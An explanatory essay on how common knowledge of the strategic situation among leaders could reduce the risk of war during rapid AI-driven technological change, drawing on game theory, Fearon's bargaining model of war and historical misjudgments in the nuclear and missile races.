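# Common Knowledge of the Strategic Situation Among Leaders During Rapid Technological Change

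## What does it mean for leaders to have common knowledge of the strategic situation?

The strategic situation between states consists of who can do what to whom, how that is changing, and how this affects each side's choices. Leaders have common knowledge of it when they all know it, all know that the others know it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists have studied common knowledge since the 1960s, mainly to explain how people coordinate. In "AI takeoff and nuclear war" (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes that policy aim to make the basic strategic situation common knowledge among decision-makers, because this should lower the risk of war while AI is transforming technology.

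An AI takeoff is a period in which AI automates research and sharply speeds up technological progress, including in military technology. Cotton-Barratt thinks the risk of nuclear war would rise in such a period, and that even someone with no theory of how the risk would change should worry. If a tenfold fall and a tenfold rise are equally likely, the fall would gain little because the yearly chance of nuclear war already seems fairly low, while the rise could be catastrophic.

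Cotton-Barratt separates two ways for peace to break down. Under *fundamental instability*, no peaceful outcome is in everyone's interest to maintain. This could happen if new technology let one country destroy another's nuclear forces before they could retaliate, or if one country were about to outmatch all the rest and could not credibly promise not to disempower them. Under *failure to navigate*, such an outcome exists but leaders miss it. They may misread their position and hold out for terms they wrongly believe are fair. Or the only workable arrangement may be so complicated and unfamiliar that nobody finds it or learns to trust it in time.

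Cotton-Barratt proposes addressing failure to navigate through research and dissemination, ways of framing AI as a challenge all countries face together, and firm commitments to share both the power and the material benefits AI brings. Another strategy, which might help with both dangers, is to speed up AI tools that help leaders make sense of events, act as judges both sides trust, or make governments more accountable to voters. But Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to grow before such tools are good enough and trusted enough to use. Cotton-Barratt calls failure to navigate the simpler danger to work on. When a reader objected that governments and their security officials hold most of the relevant information, Cotton-Barratt replied that "simpler" meant only that what needs to happen is fairly obvious, though it may be hard to bring about.

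Better knowledge would not remove every cause on the list, because some don't require anyone to be mistaken. Cotton-Barratt also counts it as a failure to navigate when a leader would gain personally from a war, or when a nation is too attached to its sovereignty to accept an agreement.

### Accurate, shared, and known to be shared

Each leader can have an accurate picture of the situation, the leaders can all have the same picture, and they can know that they have the same picture. These three conditions are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true without all three being true.

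Suppose two rival countries, North and South, each know what their own laboratories can do, but neither knows how their capabilities compare. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge: someone who knew everything the group's members know would have the answer, even if no member does. North and South could also both rely on the same faulty analysis, in which case they would agree but both be wrong.

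Suppose rumours spread of an AI system that can track missile submarines. If it worked, its owner could destroy the other side's deterrent in a single strike. The navies of North and South each secretly test the idea and find that it fails. Both leaders now correctly believe that either country could still retaliate after an attack. But North's leader doesn't know what South's navy found. For all North knows, South still believes the rumour and might, out of fear, launch its missiles before its submarines become useless. So North puts its forces on alert. South, which has the same worry about North, takes the alert as confirmation.

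In this example the fact about submarines is *mutual knowledge*, which means only that everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which every student already knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though no student has learned anything new about the instructor.

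### The definitions of Lewis and Aumann

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in the group knows it. The fact is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Since nobody can think through an infinite list of such statements, both standard accounts start from something finite that would generate the list.

The philosopher David Lewis found it in a public basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the account in Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a fact is common knowledge in a group if some event meets these conditions:

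- everyone knows that the event happened;
- anyone who knows that it happened can tell that everyone else knows too;
- anyone who knows that it happened can infer the fact from it;
- the members know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, so that each can count on the others to draw the same conclusion.

The last condition is much easier to assume of students in a classroom than of rival governments. Lewis also came to regret the term "common knowledge," because under his account everyone in a group can believe something, believe that the others believe it, and so on, even if it is false.

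*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gave the first mathematically rigorous definition of common knowledge. It starts from the states of the world that each person cannot rule out. North cannot rule out a world in which South believes the rumour. In that world, South cannot rule out others, perhaps one in which North's tracking system works. A fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every world that a chain of this kind, however long, can reach. "Both sides know the submarines are safe" is not common knowledge, because it is already false in the world where South believes the rumour.

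Aumann used this definition to prove that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. So if two leaders openly give different odds on which country will be ahead in two years, either they began from different assumptions or at some level one of them does not know what the other believes or how the other reasons. Both explanations are plausible for rival governments, and disagreement about relative strength is one of the standard routes to war.

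### Why sending messages does not produce it

Talking may not be enough to solve North and South's problem, as the coordinated attack problem shows. In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends back an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B will not attack without knowing that it arrived. A must then acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on without end.

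The proof is by induction on the number of messages delivered. If no message arrives, B does not know of the plan, so there is no joint attack. Now suppose that some number of delivered messages is not enough, but one more would be. The sender of the last message would attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver would have to attack even if it did not arrive. The smaller number of messages would then have been enough, which contradicts the supposition. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of "knows that the other knows", and a guaranteed joint attack needs infinitely many layers.

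The attack in this story represents any step that benefits both sides if they both take it but is disastrous for a side that takes it alone. For North and South, that step is standing down from alert.

Even a long run of acknowledgements, if finite, can fail to approximate common knowledge closely enough for leaders to coordinate. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with two players who have to coordinate when only one of them learns which of two games they are in. Their computers automatically confirm each message until one goes missing. However many confirmations get through, self-interested players behave as though nobody had sent any.

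Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show how a small chance of losing messages can stop two generals from coordinating an attack. Suppose one message in a hundred goes missing. The first general sends word that the enemy is unprepared and hears nothing back. Either the message was lost or the confirmation was. A lost message is slightly more likely, because the confirmation could be lost only if the message had arrived. The first general therefore puts the chance that the second never got the message at a little over 50%, and holds back. The second general can foresee this and also holds back unless a further confirmation arrives. The same reasoning applies to every later message.

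Hardly anyone thinks real people would behave like this after a dozen confirmations. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) traces the strange result to the models' implicit assumption that the players have common knowledge of one another's rationality. Without that assumption, generals can coordinate after a few messages. That seems right for allies. It is less reassuring for enemies, because coordination then requires some confidence that the other side will go ahead without working through every possible doubt, and a leader deciding whether to lower a nuclear alert may not have that confidence.

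### How near is near enough?

If leaders can't reach complete common knowledge, it is useful to ask which approximation they should aim for. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability p, such as 95%. A fact is *common p-belief* when every member of the group thinks it is true with probability at least p, every member thinks with probability at least p that all the members think so, and so on without end. This definition keeps every layer of common knowledge but allows some doubt at each one.

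How large p must be depends on the stakes. In Morris and Shin's game, a joint attack is worth 1 to each general, holding back is worth 0, and attacking alone is worth −M. A general should attack only if he thinks the other will attack with probability at least M/(M+1). If North and South play the same game, with standing down in place of attacking, and being caught off guard is 99 times as bad as a mutual stand-down is good, then North should stand down only if it is at least 99% sure that South will. If North thinks it only 90% likely that South knows the rumour is false, North stays on alert, even though both sides do know this.

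In the same analysis, the generals do better if the first sends one message and asks for no confirmation. If one message in a thousand goes missing, then once the message arrives it is common 99.9%-belief that the enemy is unprepared, and there is an equilibrium in which both attack. The endless exchange of confirmations never produces common p-belief for any p of one half or more. More back-and-forth can therefore leave the two sides less able to coordinate than a single clear statement would, if each comes to treat the next reply as a condition for acting.

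These models assume that messages can get lost but are always truthful. Rivals are less sure that the other side believes a message than that it arrived. If South dismisses one message in ten as a trick, North is in much the same position as if one in ten went missing, so even a perfectly reliable hotline will not help.

Morris and Shin add two results that bear on what leaders could do with approximate common knowledge. First, if each general suffers as much from the other's lone attack as from their own, and the enemy is likely enough to be unprepared, there is an equilibrium in which they almost always attack together, whatever messaging system they use. Rivals face a harder case, because each would much rather the other took the risk alone. Second, small doubts compound when people can adjust by small amounts. Suppose two people want to meet on a long street, at one end if it is dry and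 at the other if it is wet, and can stop anywhere in between. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is almost always right. However good the forecast, the only stable habit is for both to ignore what they know about the weather and always meet at the same spot. By analogy, an agreement that continuously adjusts each side's obligations to estimates of relative AI capability would be fragile, and one with a few fixed thresholds would have a better chance.

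### Public events

In everyday life, common knowledge usually comes from an event that everyone witnesses together. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about children playing in mud. Each child can see the mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they are. If three children are muddy, every child could already see that his statement was true. But the muddy children can work out that they are muddy only because he said it to the whole group, and they do so the third time he asks. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

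Briefing each capital separately can give every leader the same accurate picture without creating common knowledge, leaving North and South in the same position as before.

With more than two parties, common knowledge also depends on who talks to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Michael Chwe in which four people will each join a risky venture only if at least three take part. If they are arranged in a square and each talks only to two neighbours, everyone knows of three willing people, including themselves, but nobody knows that the others know it, so nobody joins. If instead three of them all talk to one another and the fourth talks to only one of the three, those three have common knowledge that they are willing, and they join. A ring of bilateral hotlines resembles the square, while a small meeting at which everyone hears the same thing is closer to the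 group of three.

Some sceptics doubt even this much. *Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than people usually suppose; many of a website's readers miss even a prominent post. Lederman's more technical argument, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from imprecise perception. Two people look at a toy boat with a mast 300 cm tall. The first allows that it might look 299 cm tall to the second, who in that case would allow that it might look 298 cm tall to the first. Repeated enough times, this reasoning implies that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm. Estimates of a rival's lead in AI are far rougher than estimates of a mast's height, so it would take fewer steps to get from "a clear lead" to "no lead". Others reply that people often know that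 no values in the middle of the range occur, which breaks the chain of reasoning. In those cases, leaders could have common knowledge of broad categories and still lack it for exact figures.

Timing is a separate difficulty, because the traditional definition requires everyone to acquire common knowledge at the same instant, so even slight uncertainty about when a message arrives prevents it. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition without this requirement, under which the sender knows when sending that the receiver will know on receiving that the sender knew, and so on. The contents of a note that a pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver can then be common knowledge, provided that pigeons always arrive and that the contents are true both when the note leaves and when it arrives. A dated statement such as "Our submarines were safe on 1 March"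 meets the second condition, but "We are level with you" may not if the situation changes quickly relative to the length of the flight.

### What the leaders would have to know

Common knowledge exists only within a particular group, and adding one uninformed member to the group destroys it. The group here consists of the main decision-makers: heads of government, their senior security officials and the heads of leading AI companies. The company heads belong in it because their companies choose what to build and are the first to learn what it can do. A president who understands the situation gains little if a rival expects the president's generals or the company heads to act on a different view.

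Part of the strategic situation is each side's *present capabilities*, or what its weapons and AI systems can do today, including those it has not revealed. Cotton-Barratt expects faster progress to increase both the amount and the value of private information. A state that believes it has a technological advantage may also be unable to demonstrate it on a small scale, because the demonstration would give its rivals a chance to learn and respond.

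Leaders also need to know *rates of change*. Two countries that are level now may be far apart in a year, and which one pulls ahead depends on research plans that each keeps secret. Estimates also go out of date sooner when capabilities grow faster. A six-month-old figure is about 3% too low if the capability doubles every ten years, but half the true value if it doubles every six months.

The strategic situation also includes the *consequences* of new capabilities. A leader can know that AI has sped up a rival's research without knowing whether or when this will produce a way to find submarines. Cotton-Barratt thinks people may not understand the strategic implications of the latest technologies, and are even less likely to understand those of technologies due within the next year, with no similar period to learn from. Lewis's condition about shared standards of reasoning is most likely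 to fail when leaders judge these consequences. For example, one government may see a weapon in a demonstration that another considers a scientific curiosity.

The last part of the strategic situation is the other side's *beliefs and fears*. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain an insurmountable lead may act just as it would if the lead were real, so the rival has to understand that mistake too. Knowledge of these beliefs is also the first to go out of date. South has to learn a fact before North can learn that South has learned it, and every further layer of knowledge takes more time. If the facts change faster than the layers build up, each side will know only what the other used to think. The best candidates for common knowledge during a takeoff are therefore coarse facts that stay true for a long time, such as that neither side can disarm the other, rather than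 who is currently ahead.

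## Why can disagreement about relative strength lead to war?

War takes lives, uses up money and often destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both governments knew how a war would end, they could agree to a similar outcome in advance and avoid these losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often fail to do so. Leaders may be irrational, or may enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon thought both explanations were important but set them aside to see whether war could still break out between governments that reason well and take all the losses into account.

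Disagreement about relative strength can lead to war mainly for two reasons. Governments have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to hide or exaggerate it. They also can't always trust each other to keep a deal that both would prefer to war. Shared knowledge helps much more with the first problem than with the second.

### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side bears costs of 10. Both think A has an 80% chance of winning. War would then give A 70 on average (80% of 100, minus 10) and B 10. Any settlement that gives A between 70 and 90 is at least as good for both as fighting. These settlements make up the *bargaining range*, whose width is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's general version, if p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides'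 costs as shares of the prize, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB.

This assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries, and that A and B can divide the territory or compensate for an uneven division. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other issues or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

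Now suppose B thinks A's chance is only 50%. B expects 40 from a war, so it will concede at most 60, while A still insists on at least 70. No settlement satisfies both. If A's estimate is right, B will turn down an offer of 30 and fight a war worth only 10 to it.

More generally, let pA be A's estimate of A's chance of winning, and pB be B's estimate of the same thing. A will insist on at least pA − cA and B will concede at most pB + cB, so a bargaining range exists only if

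pA − pB ≤ cA + cB.

A peaceful settlement is possible only if the gap between the two sides' estimates is no larger than the combined costs of war. In the example, the estimates are 30 points apart and the costs total 20, so no settlement is acceptable to both sides. If B had put A's chance of winning at 65%, both could have accepted any share for A from 70 to 75.

Political scientists use the term *mutual optimism* for cases where the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%. Here A estimates its chances at 80% and B estimates its own at 50%, for a total of 130%. Peace could have lasted if the total had been no more than 120%.

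The condition can hold even if both estimates are wrong. If A and B both believed that A's chance of winning was 30% when it was really 80%, they would agree to give A between 20 and 40. A would get a poor deal, but there would be no war, at least until A learned its real chance.

Even total disagreement about who would win can't eliminate the bargaining range if the two sides' combined losses from a war would exceed the value of the whole prize, as they would in a nuclear war over almost any dispute. But the range could disappear if a leader expected only small losses from fighting. For example, a leader who thought a new weapon could destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they were launched would expect a high chance of winning and small losses.

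### Why the two sides can't just compare notes

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Fearon notes that Blainey blamed this disagreement mostly on national moods that lead people to evade reality. But analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same facts, because war is complicated and nobody is sure how new technologies and tactics will perform. Each side may also know things the other doesn't about its own weapons, plans and allies, or about its people's willingness to endure a long war.

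In that last case, each side should realise that its own estimate leaves out what the other knows. They could agree on the odds and find a settlement by pooling their information. So ignorance alone doesn't explain the war, and something must be stopping them from sharing what they know.

A and B don't simply share what they know because each wants a good deal as well as peace. A would like B to believe that A's chance of winning is 80% if that is true, but also if the real figure is 50%, because B would then concede more. B therefore has no reason to believe A. Fearon proves a similar result in a model where one state can announce how willing it is to fight before its rival decides how much to seize. If making the announcement doesn't itself leave the state worse off, and the rival doesn't choose at random, the rival seizes the same amount whatever it hears, and the risk of war stays the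 same.

Fearon's example of a disagreement about strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50% if it attacked at once, so the two estimates added up to nearly 150%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. During 1903 it repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russia, confident that Japan would not dare to attack, made no real concessions. Japan had no good way to correct Russia's estimate, because Russia would not have believed its claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing its plan for winning would have made the plan less likely to work.

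A government's words alone may do little to convince a rival. When Russia warned in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, German leaders had already told one another to expect some bluster. A government can make itself more believable by doing something it would avoid if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputation on standing firm. But these signals convince a rival largely because they raise the risk of war, so trying to clear up a disagreement can start the fighting.

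Fearon also argues that if secrets about military strength often caused wars, leaders in a crisis would sometimes conclude that a rival who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders very commonly revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. This suggests that different readings of a complicated world may cause more of the disagreement about strength than secrets do. If so, Cotton-Barratt's proposal looks more promising, because published research can help two governments interpret the same facts in the same way, even if it reveals neither's secrets.

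### Can both sides rationally expect to win?

A rival's willingness to fight is evidence of its strength. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue on this basis that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational states. In their opening example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. They then say simultaneously whether they want to bet on having the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, in which case each also pays a small fee.

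A player who ignored the other's reasoning would bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only on a 4 or more, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should not bet on it. Bob can work out the same thing, so neither of them bets on a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, which rules it out too. Only a 6 is left, and two players with a 6 would tie and lose the fee, so nobody ever bets.

The argument about the bet also applies to war. Two rational states that see they are both ready to fight should settle instead, because at least one of them must have underestimated the other or overestimated itself. The proof assumes three things: war happens only if both sides stand firm, either side can choose a settlement until the last moment, and when war is about to begin, it is common knowledge that it is about to begin.

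In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reject the assumption that either side can always choose a settlement, because it would let a satisfied state impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. If a hotline let the satisfied state prolong negotiations whenever its rival rejected an offer, they argue, that state would never have to concede anything and the existing division would last forever. In reality, they point out, the rival would lose patience and attack.

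In their own model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic. Suppose again that the prize is 100 and war costs each side 10, and that A makes B a single offer, which B must accept or fight over. A doesn't know whether B is weak, with a 20% chance of winning, or strong, with a 50% chance. B would accept 10 if weak but would insist on 40 if strong. If A offers 40, B accepts either way and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, A keeps 90 when B is weak, but when B is strong there is a war, which leaves A with 40 on average. The low offer is better for A on average as long as A thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60%, so A may knowingly risk war to get better terms.

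Fey and Ramsay would say that this war happens because A can make only one offer, since B's refusal shows A that B is strong, and A would now offer 40. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if B could have three or more levels of strength, A might still be optimistic enough after a refusal to make another offer that is too low. Their model also implies that imperfect information can be useful. In the example, the war would not happen if evidence raised A's estimate of the chance that B is strong from 50% to 70%.

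*Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* (Debs 2020) offers another answer to the dice argument. A government may fight because it cares a great deal about the issue, even if it expects to lose, so its rival can infer little about its strength from its eagerness to fight. Debs argues that Russian officials in July 1914 were not confident of winning but preferred war anyway. When Russia mobilised, its German enemies and its French allies both celebrated.

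A later paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay, 2019), allows either side to start a war alone. It finds that mutual optimism is then never necessary for war and sometimes not sufficient. One of its examples concerns an unproven new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country secretly has either the weapon, a defence against it, or neither. A country with the weapon has a 90% chance of winning against a country with neither, but only a 30% chance against a country with the defence. All other matches are even. Peace gives each side half the prize, and the losses from fighting are small.

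A country with the weapon or the defence is optimistic, because it gives itself about a 57% chance of winning before it considers how its rival will behave. But only countries with the weapon attack. Two countries that both have the defence stay at peace even though both are optimistic, while a country with the weapon goes to war against one with neither, even though only the attacker is optimistic. In another example, neither side is optimistic, but war can still break out because each takes the other's restraint as a sign of weakness. That example also has a peaceful equilibrium, so whether there is war depends on what the countries expect of each other.

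Fey and Ramsay also show that when both sides are optimistic, fully informing only one of them leads to war. The two countries with the defence were at peace because each assumed that a rival with the weapon would attack anyway, so its own choice mattered only against rivals it had an even chance of beating. Now suppose one country learns exactly what the other has, and the other knows this. An informed country with the weapon would not attack a defended rival. The uninformed country therefore attacks, because it can no longer rule out that a rival that holds back has the weapon, and that is the opponent it has the best chance of beating.

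Informing one side prevents war in Slantchev and Tarar's model, partly because the informed country can make a better offer. In Fey and Ramsay's example the terms of peace are fixed, so it can't. Real governments can usually bargain, so the example shows a risk in special circumstances and is not a general argument against intelligence. Still, it gives some reason to brief rival governments together and to keep a channel open for revising their terms.

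### When both sides know every number

Blainey's claim also suggests that states that agree about their relative strength should rarely fight. Fearon shows that such states can still have a reason to fight if one of them is growing stronger.

Suppose the disputed territory yields 20 now and 80 later, and that a war now would decide who gets all of it. B has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later, after A has grown. A war costs each side 10 whenever it happens, and both sides know all these figures. If B fights now, it can expect 40, which is 50 from the territory minus the 10 that war costs. If B waits, A can give it at most the 20 that the territory yields now. Later A will have no reason to give B anything, because fighting for the remaining 80 would bring B only 8 on average and cost it 10. B therefore attacks now, because 40 is more than the 20 A can offer.

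Both sides would prefer a deal. The war leaves each with 40 on average. If A instead gave B the 20 now and 30 of the 80 later, each would have 50. A would gladly promise this, but once A is stronger it could keep all 80, and B could not stop it.

This is a *commitment problem*, and Fearon argues that it causes *preventive war*, in which a declining state attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger later. Fear of the peace it will later have to accept is enough to make B attack, even if B doesn't expect A to attack or think A is unusually greedy. Agreement about relative strength even contributes to the war, since B would have had no reason to attack if it hadn't foreseen its decline.

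How large an expected decline would lead B to attack depends on the costs of war. In this example, B would wait if its later chance of winning stayed above 37.5%, or if war cost each side more than 30. The speed of the decline also matters, because A can compensate B for a gradual decline with a series of modest concessions but may have nothing large enough to offer if B expects to lose most of its strength at once. A could instead give up some of the sources of its new power. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation," under which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain something too.

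An advantage to striking first narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 for each side, suppose A would win 55% of the time if it attacked first but 45% if B did. To remove both sides' temptation to attack, a settlement must give A at least 45 and at most 55. The range has shrunk from 20 to 10, so a 15-point disagreement that would otherwise have been harmless now leaves no settlement both sides would accept. If striking first changed the odds by more than 20 points, no settlement would hold even between perfectly informed rivals. Fearon thinks such large advantages are rare, and that first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war more dangerous.

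### What fast AI progress adds

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Outsiders can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellites and public sources, but these don't show which algorithms run there or what the resulting systems can do. Judging a rival's capabilities will get harder as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies inside the rival's leading project could provide much of the missing information.

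*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. It adds that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. In the bargaining model, AI makes pA and pB more likely to diverge, and neither government can easily prove its own estimate.

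Delaney worries more about commitment. The first country to build superintelligence might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no rival or coalition could restrain it. Delaney puts the chance of this at more than half if one country alone builds it. That country could break any promise it had made earlier, so its rivals' sovereignty would depend on its goodwill. They might accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence if they could be sure of getting it. Without that assurance, they are in B's position, expecting a steep fall in strength and able to act before it happens.

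Readers of the essay disputed the size of the fall. One put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, because reliably disarming a nuclear power would be hard even with superintelligence. Another expected superintelligence to look like a harmless commercial product whose military uses emerged slowly, so rivals would see nothing worth attacking.

In a 2025 contribution to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that AI will neither make a disarming first strike reliable nor provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack. Nobody could test such a strike realistically in advance, and the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements and other ways of delivering its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right,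 all-out war would still do far more harm than almost any prize is worth, and a nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI would keep its most important protection, its nuclear deterrent. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike is technically impossible.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks may fail to eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Disbelief in superintelligence would then no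 longer help prevent war, just when the danger was greatest.

### How much of the risk could better information remove?

Nobody has measured what shares of wars come from misjudgement and from commitment problems, and historians disagree. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy's view that preventive motives alone are rarely enough. In Fearon's interpretation, fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914, but German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. If wars often require both a fear of decline and a misjudgement, correcting the misjudgement can prevent some of them even when the fear is justified.

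It would be hard to prove that disagreement about relative strength had led to war in a particular crisis. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that the factors that decide which crises end in war are as unpredictable as a coin toss. Better information would change the odds of war, but its benefits would be visible only across many crises.

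If two nuclear-armed rivals in an AI race could each still retaliate after an attack, and both knew this, neither a disagreement about who is ahead nor a widening gap between them would make all-out war worthwhile. Exaggerated fears of losing this ability are therefore among the most valuable mistakes to correct, and correcting them doesn't require either side to reveal how good its best AI models are. This argument is weaker for limited attacks, such as sabotaging a data centre. The attacker has much less to lose from these, so smaller disagreements or shifts in power could make them attractive, and they could escalate.

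If AI really were about to let one country disarm another, telling the threatened country would not make it safer and might prompt it to strike. Delaney thinks more common knowledge of AI capabilities would probably reduce the risk of war overall, but acknowledges this danger and sees credible commitments as the more important remedy. For example, reliable lie detection might show that leaders intended to keep a treaty, or countries might build AI systems that refuse to help their own governments disempower other nations. Either measure would reassure a rival only if it were in place, and the rival were convinced it worked, before the balance of power shifted.

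## How far did governments misjudge their rivals in the nuclear and missile races?

Between 1939 and 1961 the United States repeatedly misjudged its rivals' progress on new weapons. It feared a German atomic bomb that did not exist, expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it came, and then greatly overestimated the number of Soviet long-range bombers and missiles. None of these mistakes started a war. Wartime papers and declassified estimates show in unusual detail what officials believed, on what evidence, and what they built as a result.

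### The German bomb

The Allies had good reasons to think they were behind. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. According to the history website HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States did. After the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use, Germany also quickly rebuilt the plant.

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones. His warning also helped his case for speeding up the American work.

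Compton was right that the Germans understood the physics, but they thought a bomb would be harder to build than the Americans did. According to the Nuclear Museum, they had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Germany kept up a modest research programme on reactors while the United States moved from research to full-scale production.

The Allies needed about two years to find this out. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere. The British could easily keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not treat the question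 as closed while any report of German uranium supplies remained unexplained.

Groves had also sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, to follow the Allied armies and seize German laboratories, documents and physicists. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had given several leading scientists university posts. The scientists refused to talk, but from their papers Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as noting that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the remaining scientists and equipment.

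The Manhattan Project continued regardless. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, to justify what the project had already done. Its leaders increasingly saw the bomb as a weapon to use against Japan, which had no bomb of its own. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once the project's original purpose had gone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, put the project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to take up uranium research, but told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

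German scientists may have made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that Heisenberg recalled an official asking him in 1944 whether the Americans could have a bomb, and answering "No" with complete conviction. In a later version of the story, Heisenberg answered that it was "absolutely possible," so neither version is strong evidence.

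### The Soviet bomb

After the war, American analysts underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 they expected the first one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, after further study, analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had settled on a more precise but less accurate forecast, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

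The forecast depended heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, while the United States and Britain controlled most of the rich deposits elsewhere and restricted exports of processing equipment. Analysts worked out which stage of the American project the Soviet one had reached, and assumed that the remaining stages would take about as long as they had in the United States. They did not believe that Soviet spies had gained anything useful from the Manhattan Project. They also gave too little weight to the advantage Soviet scientists had in already knowing that a bomb could work.

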